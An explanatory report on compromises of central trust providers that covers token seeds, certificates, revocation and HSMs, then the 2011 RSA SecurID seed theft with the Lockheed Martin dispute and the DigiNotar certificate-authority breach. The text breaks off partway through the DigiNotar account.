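# Compromises of Central Trust Providers, from RSA SecurID and DigiNotar to eMudhra

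## What trust providers hold, and why one breach reaches many customers

A trust provider is a firm whose keys, tokens or vouching other organizations rely on for their own security. Examples include makers of login tokens, services that store other people's passwords, and firms that sign the certificates browsers use to recognize a bank's website. Thousands of organizations often depend on the secrets a single provider holds, and they can seldom see how well it guards them.

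Suppose an engineering firm gives every employee a token, a small device that shows a new code every minute or so. To log in, an employee types a password and the current code. The token computes the code from the time and a seed, a secret number that the manufacturer put inside it. The firm's login server has the same seed and checks the code by doing the same calculation. The manufacturer has also kept a copy of every seed, and a thief breaks in and takes the file. The thief still has to learn which token belongs to which employee and get that employee's password, perhaps with a deceptive email. The thief can then compute the right code at any moment, and the server accepts it, even though the firm has run its network carefully and its equipment has worked as designed. The same file helps the thief against every other customer of the manufacturer. Intruders copied the seeds of RSA's SecurID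 tokens in 2011, a theft that Schneier on Security's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021) called "a harbinger of supply-chain attacks to come".

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The token and the server must each hold a copy of the seed, and anyone who can check a code can also produce one. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by giving the owner a matched pair of numbers. The private key makes signatures or decrypts messages, and the public key lets anyone check those signatures or encrypt a message that only the owner can read. A signature is a number computed from the message and the private key, so the check fails if anyone changes even one character of the message.

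The owner can publish the public key because deriving the private key from it should take an infeasible amount of computing. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) estimate that a 2,048-bit key for the RSA algorithm (which shares its name with the token maker) has a strength of 112 bits, meaning that an attacker would need about 2¹¹² operations to break it. Their estimates assume that whoever generated the key followed the rules, in particular by using enough randomness, but they add that people often don't follow them.

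None of this establishes whose public key it is. Someone who intercepts a connection can present their own key and claim to be the bank. A certificate addresses this problem by providing a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, firm or person. A certificate authority (CA), a firm that browsers or operating systems trust to vouch for keys, signs the certificate and is supposed to check the applicant's claim first. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let parties communicate safely when they have never met and may know nothing of each other.

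A CA normally keeps its most valuable key, the root key, out of daily use. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate CAs, whose keys sign certificates for customers. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA by volume, keeps its root keys offline and issues to websites from four active intermediates. When a browser connects, the website sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the website's certificate, then checks the intermediate's certificate with the key of the CA above it, and so on until it reaches a root it already holds.

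This arrangement limits the damage when an intermediate key is compromised, since the CA can revoke that intermediate and certify another. No higher CA can do this for a root. Barker and Barker point out that if a root's private key leaks, everyone who relies on it must obtain and install a new root certificate, which typically involves expensive physical procedures. In the meantime, the thief can sign false certificates and false lists of revoked certificates.

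The roots that a piece of software accepts make up its trust store. A root program decides which CAs are included; for Chrome, members of the browser's security team at Google do this. Visitors to a site whose certificate leads to no accepted root may see a warning or an error page, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). Removal from the store therefore nearly ends a public CA's business, because it can still sign certificates but few customers have reason to buy them. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) describes a milder sanction, which is to restrict a CA to particular domains.

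Unless a root program restricts them, CAs in the root store can vouch for any website. A breach at one CA can therefore harm organizations that never did business with it. A bank that buys its certificates from one careful CA is still exposed to all the others, because a browser will accept a false certificate for the bank's name from any of them.

### Why software often ignores revocation

Revocation means declaring a certificate or key invalid before it expires. Getting that declaration to every browser in time has proved much harder than making it.

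The oldest method is a list of revoked serial numbers, which the CA signs and publishes at intervals. One Let's Encrypt list that APNIC examined in April 2026 had 1,562 entries and was valid for nine days, so software holding an older copy could keep accepting a revoked certificate for more than a week. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about three thousand such lists, totalling 300 megabytes, and no browser downloads them all every day.

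A later method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), had the browser ask the CA about a single certificate while connecting. This delayed the connection and revealed to the CA which sites a person was visiting. Refusing to connect when no answer came would have let a fault at one CA cut people off from all its customers' sites, so most browsers carried on as if the certificate were good, a policy known as soft fail. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) calls this policy pointless, with good reason, because an attacker who controls the network well enough to impersonate a website can usually block the query too.

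According to APNIC, Chrome has not made OCSP queries since 2012. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown.

The remaining option is for browser makers to collect the lists and send out a condensed version. Firefox on desktop computers now does this for every revoked certificate that appears in Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of issued certificates that CAs can add to but nobody can delete from. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list includes only some revocations. Mozilla, a competitor, puts it at 35,000 of some four million, or about 1%, and APNIC found only 1,081 entries when it ran a public tool for reading the list.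 Chrome presumably includes revocations for a CA's own stolen key, but it often omits those for an ordinary website's stolen key. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes revocation as rarely effective in practice. That now seems too harsh for Firefox, but it remains fair for much other software.

The industry's other response is to shorten certificate lifetimes. The maximum for a website certificate has been 200 days since March 2026, according to SSLTrust's *What is OCSP, Certificate Revocation?*, and Let's Encrypt is moving from 90 days to 45. APNIC doubts that this helps much, since attacks now take minutes or hours, but it does limit how long an undetected false certificate stays valid.

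### What a hardware security module prevents

Organizations that hold valuable private keys commonly keep them in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without releasing it. The CA's computer sends the HSM a certificate and receives a signature back, so someone who steals that computer's disk, or a backup of it, does not get the key.

An intruder who controls the computer connected to a hardware security module (HSM) can sign anything, and the HSM prevents only extraction of the key, according to *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025). Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* adds that the credentials that unlock an HSM are often stored in ordinary files or settings on the machine that uses it, so an intruder can copy them and send requests from elsewhere on the network. The HSM's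 own logs usually lack the detail needed to identify the improper requests afterwards.

Keeping a key in a hardware security module (HSM) still limits the damage from a break-in. An intruder who must go through the HSM can no longer sign once the custodian shuts off access, while a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing until everyone else stops accepting it. Some owners also program the HSM to require several people's approval, or to limit the hours and the rate at which it will sign. These rules address misuse as well as theft, but they take custom work, and many HSMs have little more than simple access control.

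### Four ways a custodian can fail

For a customer, two things matter most about a custodian's failure: whether the customer can detect it, and whether anyone can replace the secret.

An intruder may copy a stored secret, as in the token example. The customer is very unlikely to notice, because the copying happens on someone else's network and leaves the original in place. When the thief later logs in, the code is correct. The customer might spot a login at a strange hour or from a strange place, but otherwise depends on the custodian to discover and report the theft. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst form. The secret can be replaced, but the seed is stored inside a physical token, so a new seed generally means delivering a new token to each employee. Until the new tokens arrive, the codes add little protection beyond the password.

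Sometimes an intruder uses a signing key without copying it, even when the key is kept in an HSM. The resulting signatures are mathematically valid, but the statements they support are false. Website owners have some chance of catching this. Unmitigated Risk advises them to watch the transparency logs for certificates from unfamiliar CAs, and to publish a record naming the few CAs that may issue for their domain. However, the record restrains only a CA that follows its procedures, and an intruder at the signing computer may skip them. The logs cover website certificates, but not code signatures, which computers use to check who published a program, or identity tokens, which are signed messages that tell a service who has logged in. A false code signature or token looks valid to the customer who receives it.

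Because the intruder has no copy of the key, cutting off access stops new forgeries without replacing the key. Existing forgeries remain usable until they expire or the custodian revokes them, and the custodian can revoke only those it can identify. If its records are incomplete, the only safe course may be to revoke the key itself, which also invalidates legitimate signatures. Barker and Barker note that trusted timestamps can preserve some of these by proving that they were made before the compromise.

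Theft of encrypted data does its harm more slowly. The thief cannot read the data at first, but can try keys on private machines for years, with no login server to count the wrong guesses. If the key comes from a password that a person chose, guessing the password may be far easier than searching all possible keys. Neither the customer nor the custodian can observe these attempts. The customer can learn of the original theft if the custodian notices and discloses it, and must then assume that the thief can read the data. Changing the password protects only the copy that the custodian still holds, because the stolen copy still opens with the old password. The customer can replace some of the stolen contents, such as website passwords, one account at a time, but not others, such as a private letter or a passport scan.

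A key can also be weak from the start, because the program that generated it used too little randomness or contained a mistake. An outsider may then be able to calculate the private key from the public one. This involves no break-in that could be detected, and keeping the private key in an HSM doesn't prevent it. Customers can find this failure more easily than other kinds, because anyone can examine the public key. The NIST draft requires users to obtain assurance that a public key is valid before relying on it, either by testing its mathematical properties or by accepting the word of a third party, such as a CA, that has tested them. Accepting the CA's word is easier, but it doesn't help if the CA's checks failed. Testing is also limited, because it finds only the kinds of weakness that the tests were designed to detect.

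In principle, the owner can replace a weak key by generating a new pair and getting a new certificate. But a new key from the same faulty program may be no better, and the custodian has to trace every other key the program produced. A weak key is also in doubt for longer than a stolen one, which was sound until the theft, because attackers could have broken it at any time since its owner first published the public half.

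### Why organizations use a shared custodian at all

Given these risks, an organization might prefer to hold its own secrets, and sometimes it can. A company can run a private CA for its internal websites, and Google's root policy does not cover such CAs. But doing this well is expensive. Unmitigated Risk explains that large systems may need clusters of HSMs in every region where they operate, with data-center staff to look after devices designed for manual, physical administration. Customers who find this too much work often share one HSM partition among many programs or do without HSMs. A CA that wants to be included in Chrome's root store also needs a qualified auditor to attest to how it generated its root key. A specialist can spread such costs over thousands of customers, and its staff handle keys every day. A small firm that doesn't use a shared custodian will probably have to rely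 on people without that experience.

Even a firm with unlimited money and expertise needs an outside trust provider, because it cannot vouch for itself to strangers. A first-time visitor's browser has no reason to believe a certificate signed only by the site's owner. The站 site and the browser need a third party that both already trust, which on the public web means one of the CAs in the major trust stores.

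A few certificate authorities (CAs) dominate the business. Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization*, collected certificates from popular websites in the European Union and in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In each group, Let's Encrypt had issued roughly two in five certificates, and the five largest CAs had issued more than four in five. An error or interruption at one of these CAs would affect many sites at once.

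Spreading the customers over more CAs would reduce that danger but increase another, since each additional root in the trust store is another source from which a false certificate for any website could come. Google is moving toward fewer roots. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two from each CA owner, apart from those it is phasing out and case-by-case extensions.

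## RSA SecurID, 2011: stolen token seeds and the intrusion at Lockheed Martin

RSA, a security company in Bedford, Massachusetts, sold SecurID login tokens. By 2011, some 40 million people used them to access their employers' networks, including those of banks, government agencies and defense contractors. In March 2011, intruders copied what appeared to be RSA's entire stock of token seeds. About two months later, the defense firm Lockheed Martin found intruders on its own network and concluded that the theft at RSA had helped them get in. Former RSA executives now dispute that conclusion.

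Much of the public record on RSA's side comes from WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. Its reporter, Andy Greenberg, interviewed former executives in 2021, after their ten-year nondisclosure agreements expired. They were recalling events from a decade earlier, and some had reputations at stake. These problems matter more for the dispute over Lockheed than for the sequence of events inside RSA.

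### How a SecurID code is computed

A SecurID token typically computed a new six-digit code once a minute. If F stands for the fixed formula it used and t for the number of the current minute, then

code = F(seed, t), shortened to six digits.

The formula mixes its inputs so thoroughly that the codes look random. Someone who had written down a hundred old codes still could not work out the next one without the seed.

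The customer's login server repeats this calculation with its own copy of the seed. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) describes this as the same number generator sitting in both places. RSA therefore had to send each customer a file of seeds along with the tokens, which it did on an encrypted CD.

An attacker without the seed has to guess a six-digit code. There are 10⁶ possible codes, so one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and three guesses before the server locks the account raise the chance to about three in a million. With the seed and an accurate clock, the attacker can compute the same code as the token.

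The thief still needs the user's password or PIN. If it is a PIN of four random digits, an attacker with neither the seed nor the PIN has a 1 in 10⁴ × 10⁶ chance, or one in ten billion, of guessing correctly on one attempt. Having the seed raises that chance to one in 10,000. After the theft, RSA advised customers to add a PIN or lengthen the one they had. A PIN of eight random digits lowers the chance to one in 100 million, even with the seed stolen. A longer PIN protects only against guessing, not against an attacker who has tricked the user into revealing it.

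The thief must also find out which stolen seed belongs to which person. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor*, published in June 2011, makes this sound harder than it is by likening it to finding a huge ring of keys without knowing which doors they open. If the thief can observe a single code that the target types, for instance through a fake login page, a computer can calculate what every stolen seed would have shown at that minute and discard those that don't match. A wrong seed matches by chance one time in a million, so about 40 wrong seeds out of 40 million would remain, and a second observed code would almost certainly eliminate them all. If the thief already knows which 45,000 seeds went to the target's employer, one code is usually enough, since the expected number of false matches is 0.045. Inaccurate clocks would raise these numbers somewhat, and the thief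 might then need another code.

So a thief with the whole collection of seeds could manage without RSA's customer records, but would have to do some extra work on each target. This is relevant to the argument that RSA's former executives made later.

### From a recruitment email to the seed warehouse

RSA's analysts traced the break-in to an email that reached an employee in Australia in early March 2011, with the subject line "2011 Recruitment plan" and an Excel spreadsheet attached. When the employee opened the spreadsheet, a script in it installed common malware called Poison Ivy on the PC. The script exploited a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed in Flash, its software for playing animations and video.

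Timo Hirvonen of the security firm F-Secure later analyzed this step and did not find it particularly sophisticated. He said it would have failed on a more recent version of Windows or Microsoft Office. It would also have failed if the employee had not been allowed to install programs, a restriction most security administrators recommend.

The intruders' next step surprised RSA's staff more. They used a tool to extract usernames and passwords from the PC's memory, then logged in to other machines with them. There they found more passwords, some belonging to administrators, and eventually they reached a server that held the credentials of hundreds of users. This technique is now common, and it is hard to stop with software updates alone because the receiving machine cannot distinguish a login with a stolen password from a genuine one.

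On March 8 a systems administrator noticed that someone had used an account from an unfamiliar PC and that the account's permissions looked odd. Bill Duane, a veteran RSA engineer asked for his opinion, thought the administrator was crazy. The administrator persisted, and a search found more irregular logins going back several days. Within days the investigators were following the intruders live and shutting off systems a minute or two after each attempt to enter. Several executives came to believe that at least two groups were inside at once. Sam Curry, then chief security officer, described a second trail that branched off from the first and showed far more skill.

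RSA kept the seeds on a single server known as the seed warehouse. Executives told WIRED that an air gap protected the token-manufacturing network, meaning that none of its machines were connected to a computer that touched the internet. But Todd Leetham, the analyst who tracked the intruders to the seeds, said that one server on RSA's internet-connected network could reach the warehouse through a firewall that blocked everything else. Every 15 minutes it fetched a batch of seeds, which RSA then encrypted, wrote to CDs and sent to customers.

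The intruders took over that server and passed their own requests through it from three compromised machines. Normally, it would have contacted the warehouse 36 times in nine hours. Leetham's logs recorded thousands of requests every second, and the copying lasted nine hours. Even at 2,000 requests a second, that makes about 65 million, enough to fetch a seed for every SecurID token in use if each request returned only one. The firewall controlled which machine could connect, but evidently nothing capped how much that machine could take and no alarm stopped the copying when the volume jumped.

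The intruders packed the seeds in three parts, sent them to a server they had hacked at Rackspace, a hosting company, and reassembled them there. Leetham found the server's username and password in RSA's logs and logged in, aware that this might break US hacking laws. The whole collection was there in one compressed file. Leetham typed the command to delete it, but the command failed because the intruders had removed the file seconds earlier. Deleting it might not have achieved much anyway, since Leetham had no way of knowing whether they already had another copy.

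That night Duane and a manager walked into the data center and unplugged network cables one by one, cutting off the factory, the order systems and RSA's website. They mainly hoped to protect the records that linked seeds to customers. Some staff also told WIRED that the seeds were encrypted in storage, and that unplugging the cables was meant to keep the intruders from getting the key. RSA announced the breach on March 17, nine days after the administrator raised the alarm, in a letter that somewhat played down the danger.

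### Why RSA still had the seeds

RSA kept a backup of each seed after delivery so that it could supply the seeds again if a customer's server failed or the CD was damaged. The tokens would have worked without these backups, because the customer's server could check codes without RSA's help.

Without RSA's backup, a customer that lost its own copy of the seeds would have had tokens whose codes no server could check, and would presumably have had to buy new ones for all its staff. But such losses must have been rare, and RSA kept the backups permanently on the same server that handled new deliveries, where intruders could reach them through its one open connection. If RSA had erased seeds once customers confirmed that they had a working copy, the intruders would have found only those still awaiting delivery.

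RSA used the factory link to send new seeds from manufacturing to the staff who prepared CDs, presumably because an automatic connection was more convenient than carrying the seeds by hand. Leetham described the link as necessary for the business.

### The intrusion at Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin makes fighter planes and spy satellites for the US government. In late May 2011, the blogger Robert X. Cringely wrote that a large defense contractor was replacing everyone's RSA tokens after a break-in, and two days later Reuters identified the contractor as Lockheed. In its first statement, reported by SecurityWeek, the company said it had detected the attack almost immediately and had lost no customer, program or employee personal data.

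In June the company went further, telling reporters by email that the theft of RSA's data was "a direct contributing factor" in the intrusion. According to The Register, government and industry officials told the *New York Times* that the hackers had combined some of the stolen information with other techniques to piece together the coded password of a contractor who had access to Lockheed's system. The hackers could have done this by observing one or two of the contractor's codes and matching them against the seeds, though other methods might also fit the description.

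Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity strategies, gave a fuller account at a conference in February 2013, which Threatpost reported in *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*. The attackers first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers, which Adegbite did not name, and then logged in to Lockheed's network as an authenticated user. Nothing about the login looked suspicious, and Adegbite admitted that the staff "almost missed it". The attackers were exposed because the supposed employee kept trying to open resources that the account had no permission to use.

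Lockheed's staff chose to watch the intruders before closing the account. They recorded where the intruders went and which tactics they used, then shut them out before any sensitive data had left. Adegbite reasoned that preventing every entry costs too much, so a company does better to concentrate on stopping intruders from getting anything useful out. Few of RSA's customers could have copied this. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* described a multimillion-dollar investment that makes sense only for organizations likely to face this kind of attacker. A regional bank with the same tokens would probably have mistaken the intrusion for an ordinary login.

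Lockheed is the only source for the claim that it lost nothing sensitive, and its accounts are not entirely consistent. It reported detecting the attack "almost immediately" but also almost missing it, which is hard to reconcile. Threatpost also reported that the intruders had begun to remove data in stages, which may mean that they were gathering files for a later transfer or that some less important material was taken.

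Much less is known about what happened at two other defense contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman. L-3 warned its employees that hackers were targeting the company with stolen SecurID data, according to a Wired.com report cited by The Register. There was even less evidence about Northrop. Fox News reported that the company had suspended remote access to its network, and observers speculated about the reason. Ten years later, WIRED concluded that it was still unclear how far intruders had got at either company. Northrop had helped RSA investigate the March breach, so it would have known early that its tokens might be unsafe. It may have suspended remote access as a precaution.

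### The dispute over the cause

In June 2011 Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, told customers that the company had confirmed the connection between its breach and the Lockheed attack. He was more guarded that October in his *Written Testimony* to the House intelligence committee (Coviello, 2011). He said he knew of only one instance "where it has been indicated" that stolen RSA information was a factor in another attack, and that the organization concerned had reported the attack as unsuccessful. In 2021 he told WIRED, "I don't think that Lockheed's attack was related to us at all."

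Curry, Duane and the former sales chief David Castignola made the same case to WIRED. They argued that nobody had ever confirmed that the intruders got the complete list of seeds uncorrupted and unencrypted, or that the intruders stole the customer list they would have needed to use it.

If the thieves had only encrypted seeds and no key, they could not have computed any codes, and Lockheed's account would have to be wrong. But Leetham said the connected server fetched seeds so that RSA could encrypt them for the CDs. This suggests that the seeds left the warehouse in readable form, although RSA may have used some other encryption for storage. The missing customer list is weaker evidence against Lockheed's account. The attackers did not need to know who owned every token, only which seeds belonged to the accounts they wanted, and one or two observed codes from an account would have been enough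 to identify its seed. They also didn't need the complete collection, as long as it included Lockheed's tokens.

Lockheed maintains its original position. A source with knowledge of its response told WIRED that the company had watched in real time as the intruders entered SecurID codes, and had checked that the affected users still had their tokens. Lockheed then gave those users new tokens. The intruders kept entering codes from the old ones, which no longer worked.

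This last observation is the strongest evidence that the attacker had the seed. An attacker without the seed can sometimes get a valid code by luring the user to a fake login page and passing the code on within the minute, but that would not provide a continuing supply of codes from a token the user had stopped using. Anyone who can keep producing those codes almost certainly has the seed. Lockheed could have recognized the codes because it also had the old seeds.

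The attackers' behavior does not settle where they got the seed. They could have taken it from Lockheed's login server or from the CD that came with the tokens and then behaved the same way. But someone had stolen seeds from RSA two months before, and intruders who already controlled Lockheed's login server would have had little reason to impersonate a contractor. The main weakness in Lockheed's evidence is that outsiders can't inspect it. The most specific part comes from an unnamed source, and Lockheed had an interest in tracing the failure to a supplier.

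The US government sided with Lockheed. General Keith Alexander, who headed both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the RSA breach had enabled attackers with "counterfeit credentials" to victimize at least one defense contractor (Alexander, 2012, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*). He also mentioned breaches at "some non-DoD users" (organizations outside the Department of Defense), which may mean there were more cases than the one Coviello had acknowledged.

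Alexander was in a position to know, but he described the theft loosely. His written statement refers to stolen certificates and a compromised algorithm. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2012), he mentions "certifications," underlying software, and RSA's role in PayPal purchases. None of this closely matches a theft of seeds. The testimony is good evidence that the government believed in the connection, but it does not reliably show how the attack worked. Alexander may also have relied on Lockheed's investigation, in which case his testimony adds less support for the connection than it seems to.

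Dark Reading reported at least one other attempted attack on Lockheed around the same time, which some experts blamed on the RSA breach and which led RSA to offer replacement tokens. Adegbite said Lockheed never confirmed that this attack resulted from the breach. But RSA made its offer after the May 2011 intrusion, and Lockheed had publicly called the breach a contributing factor in that intrusion. Threatpost dated the attack Adegbite described to the days after the RSA theft, which would be March or April. There may have been two intrusions that the press confused, or Adegbite may have been cautious in public about something Lockheed had already conceded.

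Lockheed's account still seems considerably more likely than that of the former executives. It includes specific observations that are hard to explain if the attackers had no seeds, and RSA endorsed it at the time. The executives can fairly reply that RSA had commercial reasons in 2011 not to contradict an important customer. But they mostly question whether the thieves could use what they took, and they offer no other explanation for what Lockheed saw.

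### Attribution to China

At the same Senate hearing, the chairman, Carl Levin, asked for examples of technology that China had stolen from defense contractors. Alexander replied that the Chinese were stealing a great deal and that some cases were public, then named "the RSA exploits". Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) took this as blaming China for the theft. That reading is natural given Levin's question, but Alexander referred only to "the exploiters" when he described the theft.

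The security firm Mandiant and the *New York Times* later published reports on a group that Mandiant called APT1. They believed it was Unit 61398 of the Chinese People's Liberation Army, based on the outskirts of Shanghai. WIRED listed RSA among APT1's targets and treated the Chinese military's responsibility for the seed theft as settled. It probably is, but if Curry was right that two groups were inside RSA, evidence that APT1 was there would not by itself show which group took the seeds.

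The only customer known to have confirmed an attack was Lockheed Martin, a maker of advanced weapons, which also suggests that the attacker's motive was not money. A criminal gang with seeds for banks around the world might have been expected to steal from them. Coviello also cited the choice of victims in 2011 when discussing the attacker's motive.

### Replacing the tokens, and what it cost

Replacing the stolen seeds required replacing the tokens. Soon after the discovery, Joe Tucci, the chief executive of RSA's parent company EMC, suggested that RSA replace all 40 million, but it had nowhere near that many in stock. The breach had also forced RSA to stop production, and the factory ran at reduced capacity for weeks afterwards. In the meantime, about 90 employees at a time telephoned customers to talk them through stopgaps such as longer PINs.

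Broader replacement began only after the attack on Lockheed. In June 2011 RSA offered new tokens to customers at high risk. Lockheed was replacing 45,000 tokens and made its workers change their passwords. Alexander testified that Cyber Command had overseen the replacement of every RSA token in the Department of Defense. He said it had seen no intrusions there related to the breach, and he attributed this partly to the replacement effort. He may well be right, but a login with a correctly computed code is easy to overlook, and Lockheed nearly missed one.

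EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, recorded a charge of $66.3 million, or $56.2 million after tax, for the expanded help to customers. EMC said it expanded the help because customers were concerned after press coverage of an unsuccessful attack on one of them and of attacks on other well-known organizations. The RSA division had revenue of $196.1 million that quarter, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of products and services, fell to 34.6% from 69.1% a year earlier. Without the charge the margin would have been about 68%, so the charge explains nearly the whole drop.

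The $66.3 million cleanup figure for the SecurID breach included a reserve for expected costs, though Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* reported it as money already spent on replacement tokens and on monitoring customers' transactions for signs of fraud. A year later, EMC reversed $23.8 million of it (EMC, 2012), reducing the total to about $42.5 million. EMC's *Form 8-K* (2012) described the reversal as a release of "excess" reserve.

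But the charge omits what RSA had already set aside in the first quarter of 2011. EMC did not report that amount separately, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The division's gross margin for that quarter works out to about 54%, down from 68% a year earlier. At the earlier margin, its gross profit would have been about $24 million higher. If the breach accounts for most of that gap, the total direct cost was about $65 million, close to the figure the press reported on a mistaken basis. That is less than two dollars for each of the 40 million tokens, which suggests that RSA replaced only a fraction of them.

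RSA survived the theft, although Leetham, the analyst who realized that the seeds were gone, had thought the company was finished. According to EMC, RSA's parent company, the division's revenue rose 13.5% in 2011, to $828.2 million, with much of the growth in products coming from security-management and compliance software. The division's gross margin fell from 69.6% to 56.8%, but EMC had quarterly revenue of $4.85 billion and could easily absorb such a loss.

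EMC's figures exclude what customers spent. Whatever RSA supplied, Lockheed still had to distribute 45,000 new tokens to its staff, and the Defense Department had to find and exchange every RSA token it used. Customers who did not qualify for replacements either bought new tokens themselves or kept using ones whose seeds had probably been stolen.

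## DigiNotar, 2011: forged website certificates and the end of a certificate authority

DigiNotar, a certificate authority (CA) in the Netherlands, had less than €100,000 in revenue from website certificates in the first half of 2011, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement by its parent company, VASCO. But browsers accepted certificates from DigiNotar for any website in the world, including Google's. In July 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue at least 531 false certificates. The next month someone used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

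Most of the evidence comes from *Black Tulip* by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), the final report of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT. DigiNotar hired Fox-IT on August 30, and the Dutch interior ministry took over the investigation a few days later. The ministry cared more about which certificates it could still trust than about the intruder's exact path, so the report's account of that path is less certain.

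### The Comodo incident and its link to DigiNotar

In March 2011 an attacker obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA than DigiNotar, by taking over the account of a reseller that could order certificates on behalf of customers. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) describes how the attacker added a new user to the account and ordered nine certificates, for Gmail, Skype, Yahoo and other services. Comodo stressed that its CA systems and the keys in its hardware security modules (HSMs) were intact. This did not protect the owners of those sites, because the attacker only needed Comodo to sign the false orders with its genuine keys.

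An internal check caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates and alerted the browser makers. It could confirm that the attacker had received one of the certificates, but not whether the attacker had received the other eight. When someone in Iran tested that one, Comodo's status service already listed it as revoked.

Mozilla did not want to rely on revocation alone, so a week after the orders it released versions of Firefox that blocked the false certificates using a built-in list of their serial numbers. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticized Comodo for trusting resellers whose network security it did not oversee, and for signing their orders directly with a root key. If each reseller had had its own intermediate CA, browsers could have blocked just the intermediate involved.

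Comodo concluded that a state had probably directed the attack, because most of the activity came from Tehran, the attacker targeted communication sites rather than banks, and the certificates were useful only to someone who could divert internet traffic. This is good evidence of an interest in surveillance, but it would also fit a private hacker who hoped to pass the certificates on.

Fox-IT found a script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers containing the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which supposedly means "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader" and had also turned up after the Comodo attack. This link proves little by itself, since anyone who had seen the phrase could have copied it. Better evidence is that someone posting online as ComodoHacker signed a small program with the private key of the false Google certificate. That person either was the DigiNotar intruder or had received the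 key from the intruder, but may have claimed credit for the Comodo attack without carrying it out.

### From a public web server to the CA servers

The intruder got in on June 17, 2011, through two public DigiNotar web servers that were running an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites. The flaws in that version were already publicly known. The intruder installed scripts that could send and receive files, which turned the web servers into a relay between the internet and DigiNotar's internal machines. Fox-IT later recovered the names of 125 files that had passed through one of them.

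A settings file on that web server held the username and password for a database in the office network. The password was the username followed by "12345!". The firewall let the web server contact the database, although the web server had not done so in the first half of June. By the evening of June 17, the intruder was running programs on the database server and spent the next two weeks using it to collect passwords and scan the network.

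The intruder built tunnels to make it easier to work on internal machines. The firewall stopped outsiders from opening a connection to the office network, so the intruder had the database server open one outward to a web server, through a port that normally carries encrypted web traffic. A remote desktop session then ran back through that connection, which let the intruder see the internal machine's screen and control the machine.

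In the early hours of July 1, a workstation in the segment that held the CA servers began scanning neighboring machines. DigiNotar's staff issued certificates from such workstations, which could reach both the customer records in the office network and the CA servers. The intruder therefore probably used this one to get from the office network to the CA servers, but Fox-IT did not have time to examine it. About a day later, the intruder was using an administrator account on the CA servers.

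The intruder needed another eight days to issue a certificate, apparently because they had to learn how the CA software worked. They tried the software's ordinary web interface, crashed one of its programs, and wrote scripts in a specialized language that came with the product. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Prins (2011) judged some of the intruder's tools amateurish and some of the scripts very advanced. On July 10, just after 1 p.m., a CA server issued the first false certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com, including Gmail's.

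### Why 24 segments and a locked room did not help

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments with a firewall between them, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the basic layout followed good practice. Two zones separated the internet from the internal network, and the CA servers sat in another segment called Secure-net. But the firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let particular machines connect across segments.

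A CA has to make some exceptions of this kind. Customers applied for certificates on a public website, and a service in Secure-net periodically collected their applications. Administrators managed the servers by remote desktop from their own workstations. A series of permitted connections led from the web servers to the CA servers and back, so the intruder did not have to defeat the firewall. The main CA server for websites later contacted the compromised web server every three hours for part of each day, probably to deliver finished certificates.

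DigiNotar had few other effective defenses. Its intrusion prevention system ran on default settings and sat outside the firewall, where it raised many false alarms. Prins found no antivirus software on the machines he investigated. These included critical servers where the intruder had left widely known hacking tools that antivirus software would normally detect.

Once inside Secure-net, the intruder needed only one more password, the domain administrator's. All the CA servers belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of computers with shared accounts, so a domain administrator could log in to any of them. Prins reported that the password was weak enough to find by automated guessing. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. Its detailed findings list traces on six, and the same administrator account would have given access to the other two.

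Staff could enter the server room only with a hand scan and a PIN, after passing through several other locked doors. These barriers would have stopped a thief from carrying off a server, but the intruder used a remote desktop session, which gave the same controls as an employee inside the room had.

DigiNotar also required a second employee to approve each application before it was sent for signing. However, it recorded these approvals in a separate administrative program, and the CA software automatically signed the requests it received. An intruder on the CA server could therefore skip the approval step.

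### Signing with keys the intruder did not have

The intruder needed more than control of the servers to issue a certificate. DigiNotar kept its CAs' private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), which would sign for a CA only after an authorized employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN to activate that CA's key. The intruder had neither the cards nor access to the HSM's room, but employees had activated the keys of many CAs and left them active.

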